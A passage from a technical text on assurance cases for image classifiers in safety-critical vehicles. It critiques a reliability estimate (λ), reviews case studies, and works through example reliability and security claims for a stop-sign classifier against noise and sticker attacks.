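These figures have two problems. First, the method assumes that the collected images already follow the profile, yet it gives extra weight to common kinds of image, which are already more numerous in the sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images show dry signs that the classifier never misreads, and 100 show wet signs that it misreads 10% of the time. The true λ is 1%, but giving each dry image nine times the weight of a wet one lowers the estimate to 0.12%. Second, the CIFAR-10 sample had 25,000 neighbourhoods, but the dataset has only 10,000 test images, so the sample apparently included training images. The adversarially trained network misclassified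 16.3% of the test images even without noise, well above its λ of 9.7%.

The case studies connect λ to the safety of a whole system. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, Dong and colleagues listed possible hazards and drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. Working down the tree from a tolerable accident probability gives the largest acceptable λ. They couldn't set the tolerable probability because data on human divers, the natural comparison, are scarce.

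Dong and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They warn that a loss this large can cancel the gain in robustness. In a third study, of a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, the method's result agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples. This supports the version of the method for few inputs but doesn't validate the version for images.

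Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, and in their templates for assurance cases each becomes a side-claim that needs its own justification.

| Assumption | How it could fail for road signs |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels are a minimum distance apart, which the data reveal | Two distant speed-limit signs differ in only a few pixels |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers collected equal numbers of every sign |
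| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The estimated minimum distance was too large |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | It always misreads one rare sign |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Rain changes neighbouring pixels together |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One error in the rain data affects thousands of cells |
| For images, the choice of neighbourhoods causes most of the uncertainty | The compressed profile is itself inaccurate |

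The template's final claim is an upper bound on λ at a stated confidence, compared with the limit from the fault tree. An "input" is the first frame in which an object is large enough to recognise, since later frames of the same object wouldn't be independent. The template has a separate branch for security, which Dong and colleagues don't develop.

### Four claims for the sign classifier

The test results in these claims are hypothetical. An assessor's degree of belief in each claim belongs in a separate note, with reasons.

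The first claim is about reliability under noise:

> When a stop sign on this city's roads first becomes large enough to read, the probability that the classifier misreads it is at most 1 in 1,000, including the effects of sensor noise and rain (95% confidence).

The quantity is a failure probability under the operational profile. The evidence could be a test with no misreadings in 3,000 encounters with different stop signs. The encounters would be drawn at random from the profile and absent from the training data. Records showing that heavy rain is three times as common as the profile assumes would defeat the claim unless the developers could show that the bound still holds. The claim supports no conclusion about attackers or about the most dangerous sign in the city.

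The second claim rules out adversarial examples within a radius:

> For each of the 1,300 images on the attached list, no change of up to 2/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers makes the deployed classifier misread the sign.

The claim is either true or false for each image, so it has no failure probability. The evidence is a verifier's proof for every image and a check that the proofs cover the exact weights and arithmetic on the vehicle's computer. One adversarial example that works on that computer would refute the claim. If the 1,300 images came from a random sample of 2,000, the assurance case could also claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 63% of such images are robust. Neither claim certifies the sign now in front of the vehicle or covers stickers.

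The third claim concerns a named attack budget:

> For at least 92% of the city's stop signs (95% confidence), the listed search methods fail to find a sticker layout that makes the classifier misread the sign. The methods have a copy of the classifier and 100,000 evaluations per sign, and the stickers may cover up to a tenth of the sign.

The quantity is the share of signs that withstand every run of every listed method. The evidence could be a random sample of 400 signs, of which 380 withstood the attacks, with logs that let another team repeat the searches. If that team ran the same methods within the same budget and broke 100 of the 400 signs, the result would defeat the claim. If a new method broke those 100 signs instead, the claim would still be true but nearly useless for security. The claimed 92% doesn't mean that attackers fail 92% of the time, because they can choose a sign that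 doesn't withstand the attacks.

The fourth claim uses an attack-potential band:

> On the assessment date, no known attack that scores below 14 points on the Common Criteria scale makes the vehicle drive past a stop sign without stopping.

Here the quantity is the lowest score of any working attack. Assessors would support the claim with a list of the attacks they considered, a test of each one or a reason for excluding it, and the points assigned to every factor. A working attack that scores 13 would defeat the claim, as would a public tool that lowers a known attack's score from 21 to 12. The claim therefore needs an expiry date and a rule for earlier review. The claim does not give the probability that someone will attack or the success rate of attacks that score 14 or more.

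### A faulty security argument and its repair

The following argument uses a real figure, the PR of the noise-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench:

1. When random noise changes each number in an image by up to 0.03, the classifier's average PR is 99.12%.
2. A perturbation of that size therefore causes a misreading less than 1% of the time.
3. An attacker limited to such perturbations therefore succeeds less than 1% of the time.
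4. The classifier is therefore adequately secure against them.

AutoAttack, with almost the same perturbation limit, made this network misclassify every test image. The first step is correct, and so is the second if it covers only random noise and images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The third needs an unstated side-claim that the attacker chooses perturbations at random, without using any information about the classifier. Stating that claim makes the mistake easy to see. This is an undercutting defeater, because the PR figure can be accurate even though the security claim doesn't follow from it. Ten million more noise samples would narrow the uncertainty in the 99.12% but leave confidence in the security claim close to zero.

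To repair the argument, the developers first move the PR figure to the reliability branch. There it has to include images that the network misreads without noise, which lowers it to 93.3%. The security branch starts again from a threat model. No evidence can rescue the original security claim for this network, because the attack has refuted it, so the manufacturer has to change the network, the vehicle or the claim. Suppose it installs a classifier that meets the third claim above and makes the vehicle stop whenever either the classifier or the map shows a stop sign. The new argument could be:

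1. The attacker has a copy of the classifier, can choose any stop sign, and can cover up to a tenth of it with stickers.
2. The named searches fail on at least 92% of signs, but the attacker will choose one of the others.
3. If that sign is on the map, the vehicle stops even when the classifier misreads it.
4. No known attack below 14 points can remove a sign from the map or stop the vehicle from using it.
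5. No known attack below 14 points that uses only such stickers therefore makes the vehicle drive past a mapped stop sign without stopping.

For mapped signs, the conclusion depends on the map, not the classifier, so assessors should focus mostly on the third and fourth steps. The claim must also say "mapped", because the attack could still work on signs missing from the map. If the city has 5,000 stop signs, 1 in 200 is missing from the map, and up to 8% of the missing signs are vulnerable to the named searches, the attack could work on about two signs. An attacker could look for them by comparing the map with the streets.
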